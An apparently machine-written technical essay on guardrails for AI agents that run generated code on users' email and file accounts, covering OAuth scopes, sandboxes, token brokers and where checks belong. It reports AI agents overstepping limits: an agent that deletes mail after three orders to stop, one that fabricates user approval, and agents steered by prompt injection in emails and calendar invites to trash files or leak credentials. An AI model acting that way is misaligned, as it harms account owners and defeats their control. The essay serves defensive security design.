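# Runtime guardrails for AI-written code that acts on a user's cloud account, and their limits

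## What the agent can do to an account, and what can go wrong

A runtime guardrail is any mechanism outside a language model's own judgement that blocks, limits, delays or records an action while a program runs. Guardrails matter most when an AI agent works on a user's real accounts. An agent is a language model running in a loop. Given a request, it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action until the task is done. People now use agents to tidy mailboxes, reorganise files and manage calendars. An agent often does this by writing a short program and running it with the user's own access, usually without a programmer reading it first.

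### How a request becomes an action

The user first grants access, typically on the email or file provider's consent page. The provider then issues an access token, a secret string that lets a program act on the account without the user's password. Each token has a scope, the named set of operations it permits. The token is kept by the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes text to it, runs its tools and applies the permission settings.

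When the user types a request, the model produces text, which may include a program. The harness runs the program, which sends its own requests to the provider with the token attached. Apart from applying rate limits and spam filters, the provider's servers check only that the token is valid and covers the operation. These checks do not establish whether the user wanted this particular message moved, whether the model misread the request, or whether text written by a stranger influenced the program.

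Some agents don't write programs and only choose from a list of tools. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a mail agent five tools, for listing up to 25 messages at a time, opening a message, moving a message to the trash, sending a message and looking up a contact. An engineer can list every action such an agent can take in one step. Every step also passes through the harness, which could count deletions and stop the agent after ten.

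Suppose a user with 12,000 messages in their mailbox asks an agent to archive about 1,800 old newsletters and then email a summary to one colleague. The test mailbox in Wang and colleagues' experiment held 460 messages and came to about 157,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process, not access tokens), or some 340 per message. At that rate, 12,000 messages would be about four million tokens, roughly four times the capacity of a one-million-token context window. Writing a program is the sensible way to do the job. Twenty lines of code can page through the mailbox, check each message's sender and date, archive the ones that match and return only a count to the model.

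Generated code, meaning a program the agent writes during the task and runs unreviewed, gives the harness less visibility into what the agent does. An agent with fixed tools would make 1,800 separate archiving calls, but with generated code the harness handles a single action, "run this program". Inside the program, a loop can repeat a call for every message, and the result of one call can feed the next. A program that combines code for reading mail with code for sending it can forward the mailbox to somebody. An agent with fixed tools can do the same, but only one step at a time. A complete list of what generated code could do would have to include every sequence of calls that the token allows.

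Errors also behave differently when code runs in a loop. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes the engineer Shyamal Anadkat, formerly of OpenAI, on how a system that gets 95% of single steps right turns chaotic over twenty. If the errors are independent, all twenty steps come out right about 36% of the time. Errors in a loop are not independent, because the code applies the same wrong test for "newsletter" to every message it processes and repeats the mistake within seconds.

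### Mistaken, steered and hostile code

The value of a guardrail depends on what we assume about the program it surrounds. The mildest assumption is that the code is an honest attempt with a bug in it. In the newsletter task, suppose the model identifies newsletters by their unsubscribe links. Airlines and banks also put those links in their notices, so the program archives 2,400 messages, including tomorrow's boarding pass. Buggy code of this kind isn't written to evade checks, so a line that halts the program at 2,000 messages would have limited the damage.

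Steered code follows someone else's instructions as well as the user's. In this example, one of the newsletters contains an instruction for any software that sorts the mailbox to send the month's invoices to an outside address. The model reads that newsletter to learn what the newsletters look like, then writes a program that archives the right 1,800 messages and also sends the invoices. A limit on the number of archived messages does not stop the program from sending them.

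Hostile code will try anything its environment permits. It might ignore the newsletters, search the mailbox for password-reset messages, and send them to an outside server along with the access token. This can happen even if the model isn't malicious, because the program may load a third-party library that someone has tampered with, or the planted text may dictate the whole program. Engineers who assume the code is hostile can count on a guardrail only for what the program cannot reach or alter. They can't count on the 2,000-message limit, since hostile code would simply leave that line out. So they run such programs in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, and may leave the token with a broker, a separate process that makes the permitted calls.

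### Planted instructions and borrowed authority

The sentence in the newsletter is a prompt injection, which is text in an email, file or web page that the model treats as an instruction even though the user did not give it. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the mailbox as one sequence of text. Developers mark the parts and train models to respect the marks, but nothing enforces the marks the way an operating system enforces file permissions on a program.

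The Hacker News (2025) reported a December 2025 demonstration in which Amanda Rousseau, a researcher at the security company Straiker, connected Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, to a Gmail account and Google Drive. The user asked the assistant to check the mail and complete any recent organisation tasks. One ordinary-looking email contained a request to clear out the Drive, and the assistant moved real files to the trash without asking for confirmation. This was a prompt injection by the definition above, because the request to delete the files came from the email's author and not from their owner. The Hacker News maintains that it was not, because the email relied on polite wording. According to PCQuest, testers had reproduced the result in controlled set-ups, nobody had yet seen it used against a real victim, and some browser makers had already changed their assistants to ask before deleting.

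This problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in the directory where it was stored, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output because it had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

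Hardy then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and each new one would need another rule. The last time he wrote out the conditions under which a program could open a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". He thinks the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and had no way to specify which it was using for which purpose. He proposes using capabilities, each of which is a single reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could only give it capabilities he already had.

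An agent sorting mail is a deputy of this sort, and in one respect a worse one. Tymshare's compiler took its instructions from a customer who was entitled to run it, whereas the agent holds the user's token and may act on text from anyone who knows the user's email address. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post on a security company's blog, predicts that agents will create more confused deputies and recommends capabilities as the solution. Capabilities would have helped with the invoices, because a program that only has the right to archive newsletters cannot send anything. But the program could still be confused, and a stranger's email could get it to archive the wrong newsletters.

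### Which harms the user can undo

The operations a mail or file account offers differ greatly in what it takes to reverse them.

| Action | What reverses it | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving a message | Moving it back to the inbox | Nothing, if a list of the moved messages exists |
| Moving a message or file to the trash | Restoring it before the provider empties the trash (after 30 days in Gmail) | Everything, once the deadline passes |
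| Deleting permanently | A backup, if the user has one | The item itself |
| Sharing a file | Withdrawing the share | Any copy that someone made in the meantime |
| Sending an email | Nothing, once it has left | Control over what the recipient does with it |
| Disclosing a password-reset message | Cancelling the reset before anyone uses it | Another account, with everything in it |

Archiving, trashing and deleting change only what the user holds, and a good backup can reverse even a deletion. Sharing, sending and disclosing give information to others, which a backup cannot undo. A password-reset message comes last because whoever has it can take over accounts the user never connected to the agent, such as a bank login or a work account. Such losses are plausible. The OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), an AI-generated entry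 in a public incident monitor, describes researchers at Zenity Labs using calendar invitations to make the same browser expose local files and credentials from a password manager.

The steps of the newsletter task therefore carry unequal risk. A user with a list of the affected messages could reverse all 1,800 archiving operations at once. Without the list, even archiving is hard to undo, because the boarding pass is now among thousands of messages that the user archived on purpose. The single email to a colleague is the only step that nobody can take back if it has the wrong contents or goes to the wrong address.

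### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant she ran on a Mac mini, had deleted her email while she tried to stop it from her phone. No attacker was involved. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old mail in some of her other accounts when she told it to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete. She also told it "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

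The real inbox was much bigger and triggered compaction. When a session comes close to filling the model's context window, the harness has a model write a summary of everything so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Yue's explanation is that the summary left out her instruction to wait.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots, which show the agent running commands it had written itself. One command searches the inbox twenty messages at a time. Comments in the code describe a plan to trash everything from before 15 February that was not on a keep list, and to keep looping until nothing old remained. Between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening, Yue asked what was going on and then told the agent three times to stop, the last time in capitals, but it kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on the machine. Killing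 the processes worked because it did not depend on the model, whereas her messages were only text that the model might or might not act on.

How much mail the agent removed from the inbox is unclear. Goldman writes that it deleted Yue's entire inbox. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the agent's message afterwards, which said it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". That message is also generated text and less reliable than a log, but it fits the commands in the screenshots better than Goldman's account does. If the message is accurate, Yue could probably have recovered most of the mail. The evidence for the cause also comes only from Yue. She told one questioner that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, and that she had not worked out whether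 she had missed one.

Her explanation is plausible, because Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox experiment on the case and got the same failure. Their agent, running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, was told to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until instructed. It went through the mailbox until the session passed 100,000 tokens, when the harness compacted the session into a summary. The researchers continued each of twenty such sessions in five ways, with phrases such as "Keep going." that did not authorise any deletions. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any session. Afterwards, it deleted mail in 30 of the 100 continuations, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Twenty starting sessions and a single model make a small sample, so the 30% rate doesn't predict how often other agents would fail, but the difference from zero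 is hard to attribute to chance.

Studies disagree on how often summaries lose such instructions. Wang and colleagues tested several compaction methods on simulated long sessions and found that only 17% of the inserted constraints survived. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of 269 user constraints survived. Part of the gap must come from the set-ups. Wang and colleagues mostly used open-weight models and, in their standard test, stated each constraint only once, at the start of a transcript often stitched together from unrelated ones. The 81% also combines kinds of constraint that survived at different rates. Summaries lost 6.2% of the statements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest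 that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which does not include orders to hold back. Yue's instruction was an order of this kind.

Better summaries would only partly solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 continuations. In one, it generated a statement resembling the user's approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same turn. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote a "hard rule" in its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval first. Like the repeated instruction, that rule is text the model reads, so it works only when the model follows it.

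The published accounts describe no mechanism outside the model's judgement that could have stopped the agent from deleting the mail, although Hindustan Times writes that it "bypassed its guardrails". Yue's sentence was a request, which worked only while it stayed in the context and the model complied. The mailbox in the experiment had the same gap, since its delete tool ran whenever the model called it, without a confirmation prompt. If the agent's credential had not covered deletion, it would have deleted nothing in any of the 100 continuations, whatever the summary left out.

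## Limiting what the credential permits

The first limit an engineer can set on an agent is the scope of its token. Most large mail and file providers issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an app limited access to their account without revealing their password.

### How OAuth grants access

The developer first registers the app with the provider and receives a client ID, which identifies the app. When a user wants to connect an account, the app sends them to the provider's consent screen, along with the client ID and the scopes it wants. The user signs in there and sees a description of each scope. If they agree, the provider gives the app a one-time code, which the app exchanges for an access token.

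An access token usually expires after about an hour. To keep working beyond that, the app needs a refresh token, a secret it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. Microsoft has apps request one explicitly, through a scope called offline_access. An agent that tidies the mailbox every night needs a refresh token, but an agent that runs once while the user is present can do without one. The user or an administrator can revoke the grant at any time.

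The provider checks every request against the token's scopes. According to Nylas, a company that sells email interfaces, Microsoft Graph (the programming interface for Microsoft 365) rejects requests outside those scopes with a "403 Forbidden" error. Because this check runs on the provider's machines, mistaken, steered or hostile code cannot edit or skip it. Scopes also require very little work from the engineer.

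But the limit applies to only one token, so a program that finds a broader credential on the same machine can use that instead. Microsoft also allows apps to request new permissions while they are running, so a steered agent could show the user a genuine consent screen, and the user might accept. A few administrative permissions let an app widen its own access. Microsoft's reference warns that AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, which an agent that sorts mail doesn't need, allows an app to grant itself additional privileges.

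Google also reviews apps that request what it calls restricted scopes, the ones that expose the most data. According to Google's *Restricted scope verification*, the developer must show that the app is of a permitted type and may have to pass a security assessment. The review doesn't cover the programs that an agent inside the app later writes.

### The main permissions

The table covers the permissions that matter most to mail and file agents. The Gmail rows follow Google's documentation, and the Drive rows follow *Google Workspace · OAuth*, an independent list from September 2026. The rows for files on Graph rely mainly on Microsoft's permissions reference.

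| Service | Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | gmail.metadata | Seeing labels and headers (sender, subject, date), but no message bodies |
| Gmail | gmail.readonly | Reading all messages and settings |
| Gmail | gmail.labels | Seeing and editing the list of labels |
| Gmail | gmail.send | Sending email |
| Gmail | gmail.compose | Managing drafts and sending email |
| Gmail | gmail.modify | Reading, composing and sending email, changing labels, moving messages to the trash |
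| Gmail | gmail.settings.basic | Changing settings and filters |
| Gmail | mail.google.com | Everything gmail.modify allows, plus immediate permanent deletion |
| Drive | drive.file | Creating files, and changing those the user opens with the app or picks for it |
| Drive | drive.readonly | Seeing and downloading every file |
| Drive | drive | Seeing, changing, deleting and sharing every file |
| Graph | Mail.ReadBasic | Reading mail without bodies, previews or attachments |
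| Graph | Mail.Read | Reading mail |
| Graph | Mail.ReadWrite | Creating, reading, changing and deleting mail, but not sending it |
| Graph | Mail.Send | Sending mail |
| Graph | Files.Read | Reading files in the user's own OneDrive |
| Graph | Files.ReadWrite | Reading and writing files in the user's own OneDrive |
| Graph | Files.ReadWrite.All | The same, plus files that others have shared with the user |
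| Graph | Files.SelectedOperations.Selected | Nothing until someone assigns the app a particular file or folder |

An engineer can lose these distinctions between scopes by connecting through IMAP, an older mail protocol that works with almost every provider. An app that uses IMAP with Gmail needs mail.google.com, the broadest scope, according to Google's *Restricted Scopes*. Microsoft's IMAP permission likewise gives an app the same access to the mailbox as the user has.

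Convenience also leads to broad scopes. Google tells developers to choose the narrowest scope possible, and its policy forbids them to "future proof" an app by requesting access for features they haven't built yet. But the set-up guide for a Gmail library in the Ballerina programming language tells developers to authorise every Gmail scope except the one for metadata. A newsletter program using a token with those scopes could change the user's filters and permanently delete the whole mailbox.

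### The narrowest scope for the newsletters

Archiving a message in Gmail means removing its Inbox label. The gmail.labels scope does not permit this because it only covers creating, renaming and deleting the labels themselves, as EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference* explains. Google's *Method* page for changing labels in bulk lists three scopes that permit archiving. Of these, gmail.modify is the narrowest an ordinary user can grant, since mail.google.com is broader and gmail.modify.restricted is for administrators working on their organisation's mailboxes.

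The gmail.modify scope permits far more than archiving. A program with this scope can read all 12,000 messages, and Google's reference pages list the scope as sufficient for sending messages and moving them to the trash. The program cannot bypass the trash to delete a message permanently, or create a filter that would keep acting after the program ends. So the worst that mistaken code can do to the mailbox itself is move everything to the trash, which the user can reverse for 30 days. However, code steered by an attacker can still email the month's invoices to a stranger.

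The damage can also happen quickly, because Google accepts up to 1,000 messages in one label-changing request. Two requests can archive the 1,800 newsletters, and twelve can archive the entire mailbox.

In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, a token without deletion rights would have kept the mail safe. But no Gmail scope for ordinary users allows archiving without also allowing trashing, so the token alone cannot provide that protection when an agent needs to archive mail.

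Microsoft divides the operations differently. Its Mail.ReadWrite permission covers moving a message to an archive folder and deleting it, but not sending. An agent with only this permission could not email the invoices from the user's account, but it could draft the summary for the colleague and leave the user to send it. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, a connector that gives agents access to Outlook, works this way. Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook* connector instead requests permission to read, change and send mail, change mail in shared mailboxes, edit calendars and refresh its own tokens. It marks each tool that changes data as needing write authority, but that restriction applies only within the connector. Any program that obtained the token could use all of these permissions.

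Mail.ReadWrite currently also lets an app alter messages the user has already received, which many users who granted it probably didn't realize. A hostile program could change the bank details in a supplier's invoice and leave the message in the inbox. Microsoft announced in *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) that from 31 December 2026 it will block apps from changing the subject, body or recipients of received mail unless they hold a new permission, which an administrator must approve.

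A Gmail user can limit access further by splitting the task between two tokens. The generated program gets a token with the gmail.metadata scope, which lets it see who sent each message and when, and it returns a list of messages to archive. A short program that an engineer wrote and checked in advance holds the gmail.modify token and archives the messages on the list. The generated code can't send mail from the account or read the text of any message, but it can still list a message that should stay in the inbox, such as a boarding pass.

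### What a scope cannot express

The user's request covered only about 1,800 old newsletters and one email to one colleague. None of the permissions in the table can be limited to a date range, a number of messages or a recipient. A scope also cannot be limited to a purpose, so a token that lets the program send the summary to the colleague also lets it send the invoices to a stranger. An engineer who wants to limit recipients or amounts has to put that check somewhere else, for instance in the functions the program calls.

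A mail scope is much broader than one of Hardy's capabilities, because it allows a kind of operation on everything in the account. Gmail's scopes for add-ons, small apps that appear beside an open email, come closest to a grant for a single message. They let an add-on see a message while the user is interacting with it. But these scopes are impractical for an agent archiving 1,800 newsletters, because the user would have to open each one.

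A cautious user might grant only gmail.readonly and do the archiving by hand. That removes the danger of lost mail, and if the code is merely mistaken, the worst result is probably a bad list. Steered or hostile code can still do serious harm through password resets. Anyone who knows the user's address can request a reset from a shop or a bank, and a program with read access can copy the link from the email. Some services skip the password and email a "magic link" that signs in whoever opens it.

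To exploit such a link, the attacker needs a way to get it out of the program, such as an open network connection. A read-only token doesn't affect whether that connection exists, but it does prevent the program from deleting the reset message, so the user may notice it. Restricting the program to headers, with gmail.metadata or Mail.ReadBasic, gives more protection because reset links are in the bodies of messages. However, some services put one-time sign-in codes in the subject line, which the program can still read.

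### What a stolen token opens

Most access tokens work for whoever presents them. A thief does not need the user's password or phone, and the provider may notice nothing unusual, since the requests come under the client ID of an app the user approved. The token's scope limits what the thief can do, and the access can last longer if the thief also took a refresh token.

Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* describes this pattern in two 2026 breaches, at Vercel, which hosts web applications, and Composio, which connects AI agents to other services. According to the article, the attackers used an OAuth token stolen from a supplier to read data in Gmail and Drive. They could then move on to other systems with passwords stored in Drive and reset or magic links found in the mail. The article is weak evidence for exactly what happened at either company, because it merges the two breaches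 into one sequence and comes from Material, a company that sells protection against such attacks. But every step in the sequence uses only the access that a broad mail and file grant permits.

An access token expires within hours, and Google cancels refresh tokens that include Gmail scopes when the user changes their password. The article therefore overgeneralizes when it describes the stolen tokens as surviving password resets and never expiring. Refresh tokens for Drive alone do survive a password change, so a user who changes their password after a break-in may leave the thief with access to their files.

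Theft from a supplier matters for agents because the company that runs an agent often stores refresh tokens for all its customers. An attacker who breaks into that company can reach a user's mailbox even if the user keeps their own computer secure. Google's policy requires developers to encrypt stored tokens. Encryption protects the tokens on a stolen disk or backup, but the running service has to decrypt them to use them, and an attacker who controls the service can do the same. Generated code adds another risk if the token is kept in the environment where the code runs, which is why the token is left with a broker.

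Material's article argues that an agent can take the same steps as the attackers without any theft, if its scope is broader than its task requires and it reads something that misleads it. This is true of the newsletter program. A misled program with gmail.modify has the same access to the mailbox as a thief with the stolen token, although it loses that access when the harness stops it.

### Giving the agent less to reach

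If no scope matches the right part of an account, the user can sometimes still limit the token to that part. The best options are for files. With drive.file, an app can reach only the files it creates and those the user opens with it or picks for it. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers to use this scope instead of the broad Drive scopes, and LangChain, a popular library for building agents, uses it by default to load Drive documents. Such a grant is close to one of Hardy's capabilities, because the user both identifies a file and permits its use by choosing it.

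Microsoft's version for OneDrive and SharePoint, its service for shared company files, takes more steps. Microsoft says an app has no access until an administrator consents to the Selected permission for it, someone with sufficient rights assigns it a role on a particular file or folder, and the app obtains a token that contains the permission. The role can be as narrow as "read", but an app with access to a folder can reach every file in it, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026) points out. A user who assigns a folder may therefore expose sensitive files they forgot were in its subfolders.

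Per-file access stops all three kinds of code from touching files outside the grant, but a program with write access can still ruin every file inside it. The method suits a user who knows in advance which files the task needs, but an agent asked to find duplicates across a whole Drive cannot work from a handful of chosen files.

Neither provider offers an equivalent for a mailbox, so there the user would need a second account. A filter in the main mailbox could forward copies of newsletters from known senders to an account that exists only for the agent, which could then read them and email a summary from its own address. Even a hostile program could leak no mail except newsletters, and it would receive a password reset link only if the filter forwarded one by mistake. This setup works well for summarising mail but poorly for tidying it, because the originals stay in the main mailbox, and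 either the user has to archive them or the agent needs a token for that account.

In a company, the same idea works for files and for apps that run without a signed-in user. Under Microsoft's rules, an app acting on behalf of a user can do only what both the user and the app are permitted to do. If an administrator creates a user for the agent and shares one folder with it, even a broad token for that user reaches only that folder and whatever the company has opened to everyone. An app that runs without a signed-in user can receive access to every mailbox in the organisation, but an Exchange policy can confine it to one. PoliteMail, which makes software for internal company email, advises customers to set such a policy for its own app.

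Shorter token lifetimes mainly help when a token leaks from a finished task. Access that expires in an hour is then much better than access that lasts indefinitely, and engineers should not request a refresh token for a task that runs once. But expiry does little to limit damage during the task. In about three minutes, Yue's agent ignored three orders to stop, and the two requests that archive 1,800 newsletters take seconds. An expiry time short enough to interrupt a harmful program would also interrupt most useful ones.

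### An identity for each agent

Users often connect several automations to one account. If these share a client ID and a token, each has every permission that any of them needs, and the provider's records don't show which one acted. Giving each automation its own client ID solves both problems. For example, one that sends newsletters gets mail scopes, one that files receipts gets Drive scopes, and an administrator can revoke either one's access without affecting the other.

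Google's Workspace Studio lets employees build automated "flows" without writing code. Flows could originally draft an email but not send it. In August 2026, Google introduced controls that limit each flow to the privileges it needs, though the flow still acts for its owner. *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced these controls along with flows' new ability to carry out actions such as sending email.

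*Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) describes how Studio creates a separate OAuth client ID for each flow and gives it a minimal set of scopes, a subset of the owner's permissions. A flow that sends email through Gmail has no access to Drive or Chat. Audit logs record both the flow and the user whose authority it used, and an administrator can withdraw a single scope, such as Drive access, from a single flow. At launch, these protections applied only to newly created flows. Google promised to support existing flows later but gave no date, so a company that relied on Studio before August may have flows with and without these protections.

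The separation between applications does not divide the data within any one of them. Quinney, a product manager at Google, writes that an attacker who compromises a Gmail flow through prompt injection is limited to the user's "Gmail corpus and relevant Gmail actions". An attacker who compromises a newsletter flow could therefore still reach the user's invoices and every password reset message. Google offers other controls, including a setting that requires approval before a flow emails someone outside the company. Neither of Google's posts reports a test of how much a compromised flow can do with these controls in place.

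Users outside Studio can get part of the same benefit by registering a separate client ID for each agent they run. Separate IDs would help them find out afterwards which agent had sent the invoices and revoke only that agent's access. They would not stop the email, because a steered agent keeps its client ID and scopes, so Google's servers still accept its requests.

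## Isolating the code and placing the check

An engineer who wants a finer check than a scope has to decide where to put it. Security engineers still judge such decisions by a standard that James P. Anderson set out in 1972 in the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and some of them could write and run their own programs. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that decides whether to allow each access a program requests. The system must invoke the monitor on every access, no program can be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

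These requirements suit generated code because Anderson also assumed that whoever wrote the program might be hostile. A provider's scope check meets the first two because it runs on the provider's servers. Outsiders can't judge whether it meets the third because they can't see the check's code. A finer check, such as a limit of 2,000 archived messages, should come as close to meeting all three as the engineer can manage.

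### A wrapper in the same process

The simplest place for the check is a wrapper, a small set of functions that the engineer gives generated code instead of the provider's full programming interface. For the newsletter task, one function might list senders and dates, another might archive a message but refuse once 2,000 have been archived, and a third might email the summary to the colleague. The agent's program imports the wrapper like any other library.

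This kind of wrapper prevents accidents. If a program misclassifies airline notices as newsletters, the wrapper stops it at its 2,001st call. A typing error can't send the summary to the wrong person, because the third function doesn't take an address.

But an imported library runs in the same process as the program, and operating systems assign permissions to whole processes. The wrapper needs the token to call Gmail, so the token must be in memory or in a file that the rest of the program can also read. The program can then use the token to call Gmail directly, and it can also overwrite the wrapper's count. The wrapper is small enough to verify, but it fails Anderson's other two requirements, so it offers no protection against hostile code.

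With steered code, the outcome depends on how the model reacts to a refusal. The wrapper has no function for sending the invoices to a stranger, so a program that uses only the wrapper can't do it. The model might then write a second program that calls Gmail without the wrapper. Agents work around ordinary obstacles, such as a missing library, in much the same way, and users value them for it.

Some language runtimes enforce a boundary inside one process. A WebAssembly module, for example, can call only the functions its host program supplies. Adding a boundary to a language that lacks one is much harder. Python once included a module, rexec, for running untrusted code in a restricted mode, but Python's developers disabled it in version 2.3 because it had known security holes they couldn't easily fix.

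### Leaving the token outside

The engineer can do better by moving both the token and the check out of the program's reach. The program first needs a sandbox that doesn't contain the token, which takes some care because many sandboxes restrict writing more than reading. According to Anthropic's early 2026 documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the working directory but can read most of the computer. A user with a mail token elsewhere on the disk would have to block that location explicitly. The cloud version of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles secrets more strictly. According to its documentation, the service supplies them while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts.

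Next, the engineer blocks egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox, except a single connection to the broker. Otherwise a program without the token could still send whatever it had read to any server on the internet. The block also stops harmless traffic, such as library downloads partway through a task, so the engineer has to install what the program will need beforehand.

The broker runs outside the sandbox and holds the token. The program sends the broker a request to archive the message with a certain ID, instead of calling Gmail directly. The broker checks the request against its rules and, if they permit it, attaches the token, calls Gmail and returns the result.

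Anthropic built a very similar system for the web version of Claude Code, which edits programmers' projects on GitHub. According to its engineering post *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the real GitHub credential stays outside the sandbox, and the program inside has a narrower credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks, among other things, that the program is changing only the session's own branch (a separate copy of the project), then attaches the real credential and forwards the request. A mail broker would check the recipient instead of the branch. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a comparable design for company agents, in which the application's backend sends an email after someone has approved it.

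A broker needs more than a secure place to store tokens. Google's *Agent Identity Auth Manager for ADK* documents a preview feature of the company's toolkit for building agents. The feature stores OAuth credentials, exchanges tokens and logs access to them, which helps protect against theft from a disk or a configuration file. But if this or any similar store passes a token to the process that runs generated code, the code can do anything the token's scope allows.

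The broker protects against mistaken code no better than the wrapper did. It does better when the code is steered, because a request to send invoices to a stranger fails no matter how many programs the model writes. Hostile code can't read the token or reset the count, but it can still send any request that the rules allow. For example, it could archive 2,000 messages of its choosing and put the invoices into the one email that the colleague is due to receive.

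A broker can also stop an agent without the model's cooperation. If Yue's agent had reached her mail through a broker she could switch off from her phone, she would not have had to run to her Mac mini.

The design does well on two of Anderson's criteria. Every access goes through the broker as long as the sandbox contains no token and no other way out, and a broker for one task can be a few hundred lines that an engineer reads in an afternoon. Tamper resistance is harder because it depends on the sandbox, which is much larger than the broker. On a home computer, it also depends on programs outside the sandbox, since those running under the user's login can often read the broker's files and could take the token from them.

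### What a sandbox shares with the host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the program inside shares with the host, the computer running the sandbox. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out every file and network operation.

| Kind of sandbox | What the program shares with the host | What a program would have to defeat to get out |
|---|---|---|
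| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, and whatever files the rules leave readable | The kernel's rules, or a gap in how someone wrote them |
| Container | The kernel, but not the view of files, processes and network | The kernel |
| Small virtual machine | The processor and a thin layer of software that divides it | Its own kernel, then that layer |

Claude Code and Codex both use operating-system sandboxes when they run on a programmer's own machine. On macOS, both use Seatbelt. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap and Codex uses kernel features. By default, Codex can write only to the project folder and has no network access. These sandboxes suit a laptop because they start instantly and let the agent work on the user's real files. Their rules also apply to any program that a sandboxed program starts.

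Containers give the program its own file system and its own list of processes, so an engineer can leave the token out instead of hiding it. But the program still sends its requests to the host's kernel. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, which nobody can analyse completely, and a single flaw in the wrong place could let a program escape its container. OpenAI uses containers for the cloud version of Codex.

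A small virtual machine brings its own kernel, and the layer beneath it can be much smaller. *Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020) describes the layer Amazon built to run many customers' code on shared computers. It has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a widely used general-purpose alternative, and can start a virtual machine in about an eighth of a second. This design comes closest to meeting Anderson's third requirement, although 50,000 lines is still a lot to verify.

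An operating-system sandbox with a carefully chosen list of readable files is probably enough to protect one user's mailbox on one laptop from mistaken and steered code. A company that runs programs for thousands of customers on the same computers has more reason to assume hostile code and use virtual machines. None of these sandboxes helps if the engineer puts the token inside and leaves the network open, because a hostile program could then read the mailbox and send out its contents without escaping the sandbox.

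### Addresses and accounts

Many engineers skip the broker and let the sandboxed program call the provider directly, with an allowlist that names only the provider's web address. The allowlist blocks connections to other servers, but it doesn't limit which account on the permitted server receives data.

Gmail uses the same address for all its users. The token distinguishes a request to the user's mailbox from one to a stranger's, but it is encrypted, and an ordinary egress filter can read only the address. If hostile code had a credential for the stranger's account, it could deliver the invoices there, and the filter would log normal Gmail traffic. File storage and code hosting services have the same weakness. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let data out, and explains that its proxy restricts domains without inspecting the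 traffic.

A company can have its proxy decrypt traffic and check which account each request uses. Google and Microsoft also support a header that the proxy can add to requests so that people on the company's network can sign in only to accounts of approved organisations. Both measures require intercepting encrypted connections, which few individuals would want to set up at home.

A broker mostly settles which account the code can use, because the sandbox can't reach Gmail directly and the broker has a token for only one mailbox. The code could still email anyone from that mailbox and share the user's Drive files with anyone, so the broker's rules also need to cover recipients.

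### Four places for the check

A gateway is a separate service that receives an agent's requests to its tools and either passes them on or refuses them. The broker is a gateway that also holds the token. An engineer can put the check in the gateway, in the program's own process, in the harness or on the provider's server.

| Where the check runs | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| In the program's process | Every call to the wrapper, with its details | Calls that don't use the wrapper |
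| In the harness | The user's request, the conversation and the text of the program | What the program does once it is running |
| At a gateway | Each request that passes through, with its contents | Requests by any other route, and the user's wording unless the harness supplies it |
| At the provider's server | Every request to the account, from any machine | What the user asked for, and anything the program sends elsewhere |

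The harness is the only one of the four that has the user's own words, so it could detect that a request about newsletters has produced a program that mentions invoices. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness built around this position. The model only proposes an action, and the host application decides whether to carry it out, based on permission modes, file and network limits, and the user's consent. It also keeps a structured record of each decision. Jin and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantees and don't measure how many harmful actions their design stops. If the proposed action is "run this program", the harness can approve or refuse the program as a whole, but not each of the 1,800 calls inside it.

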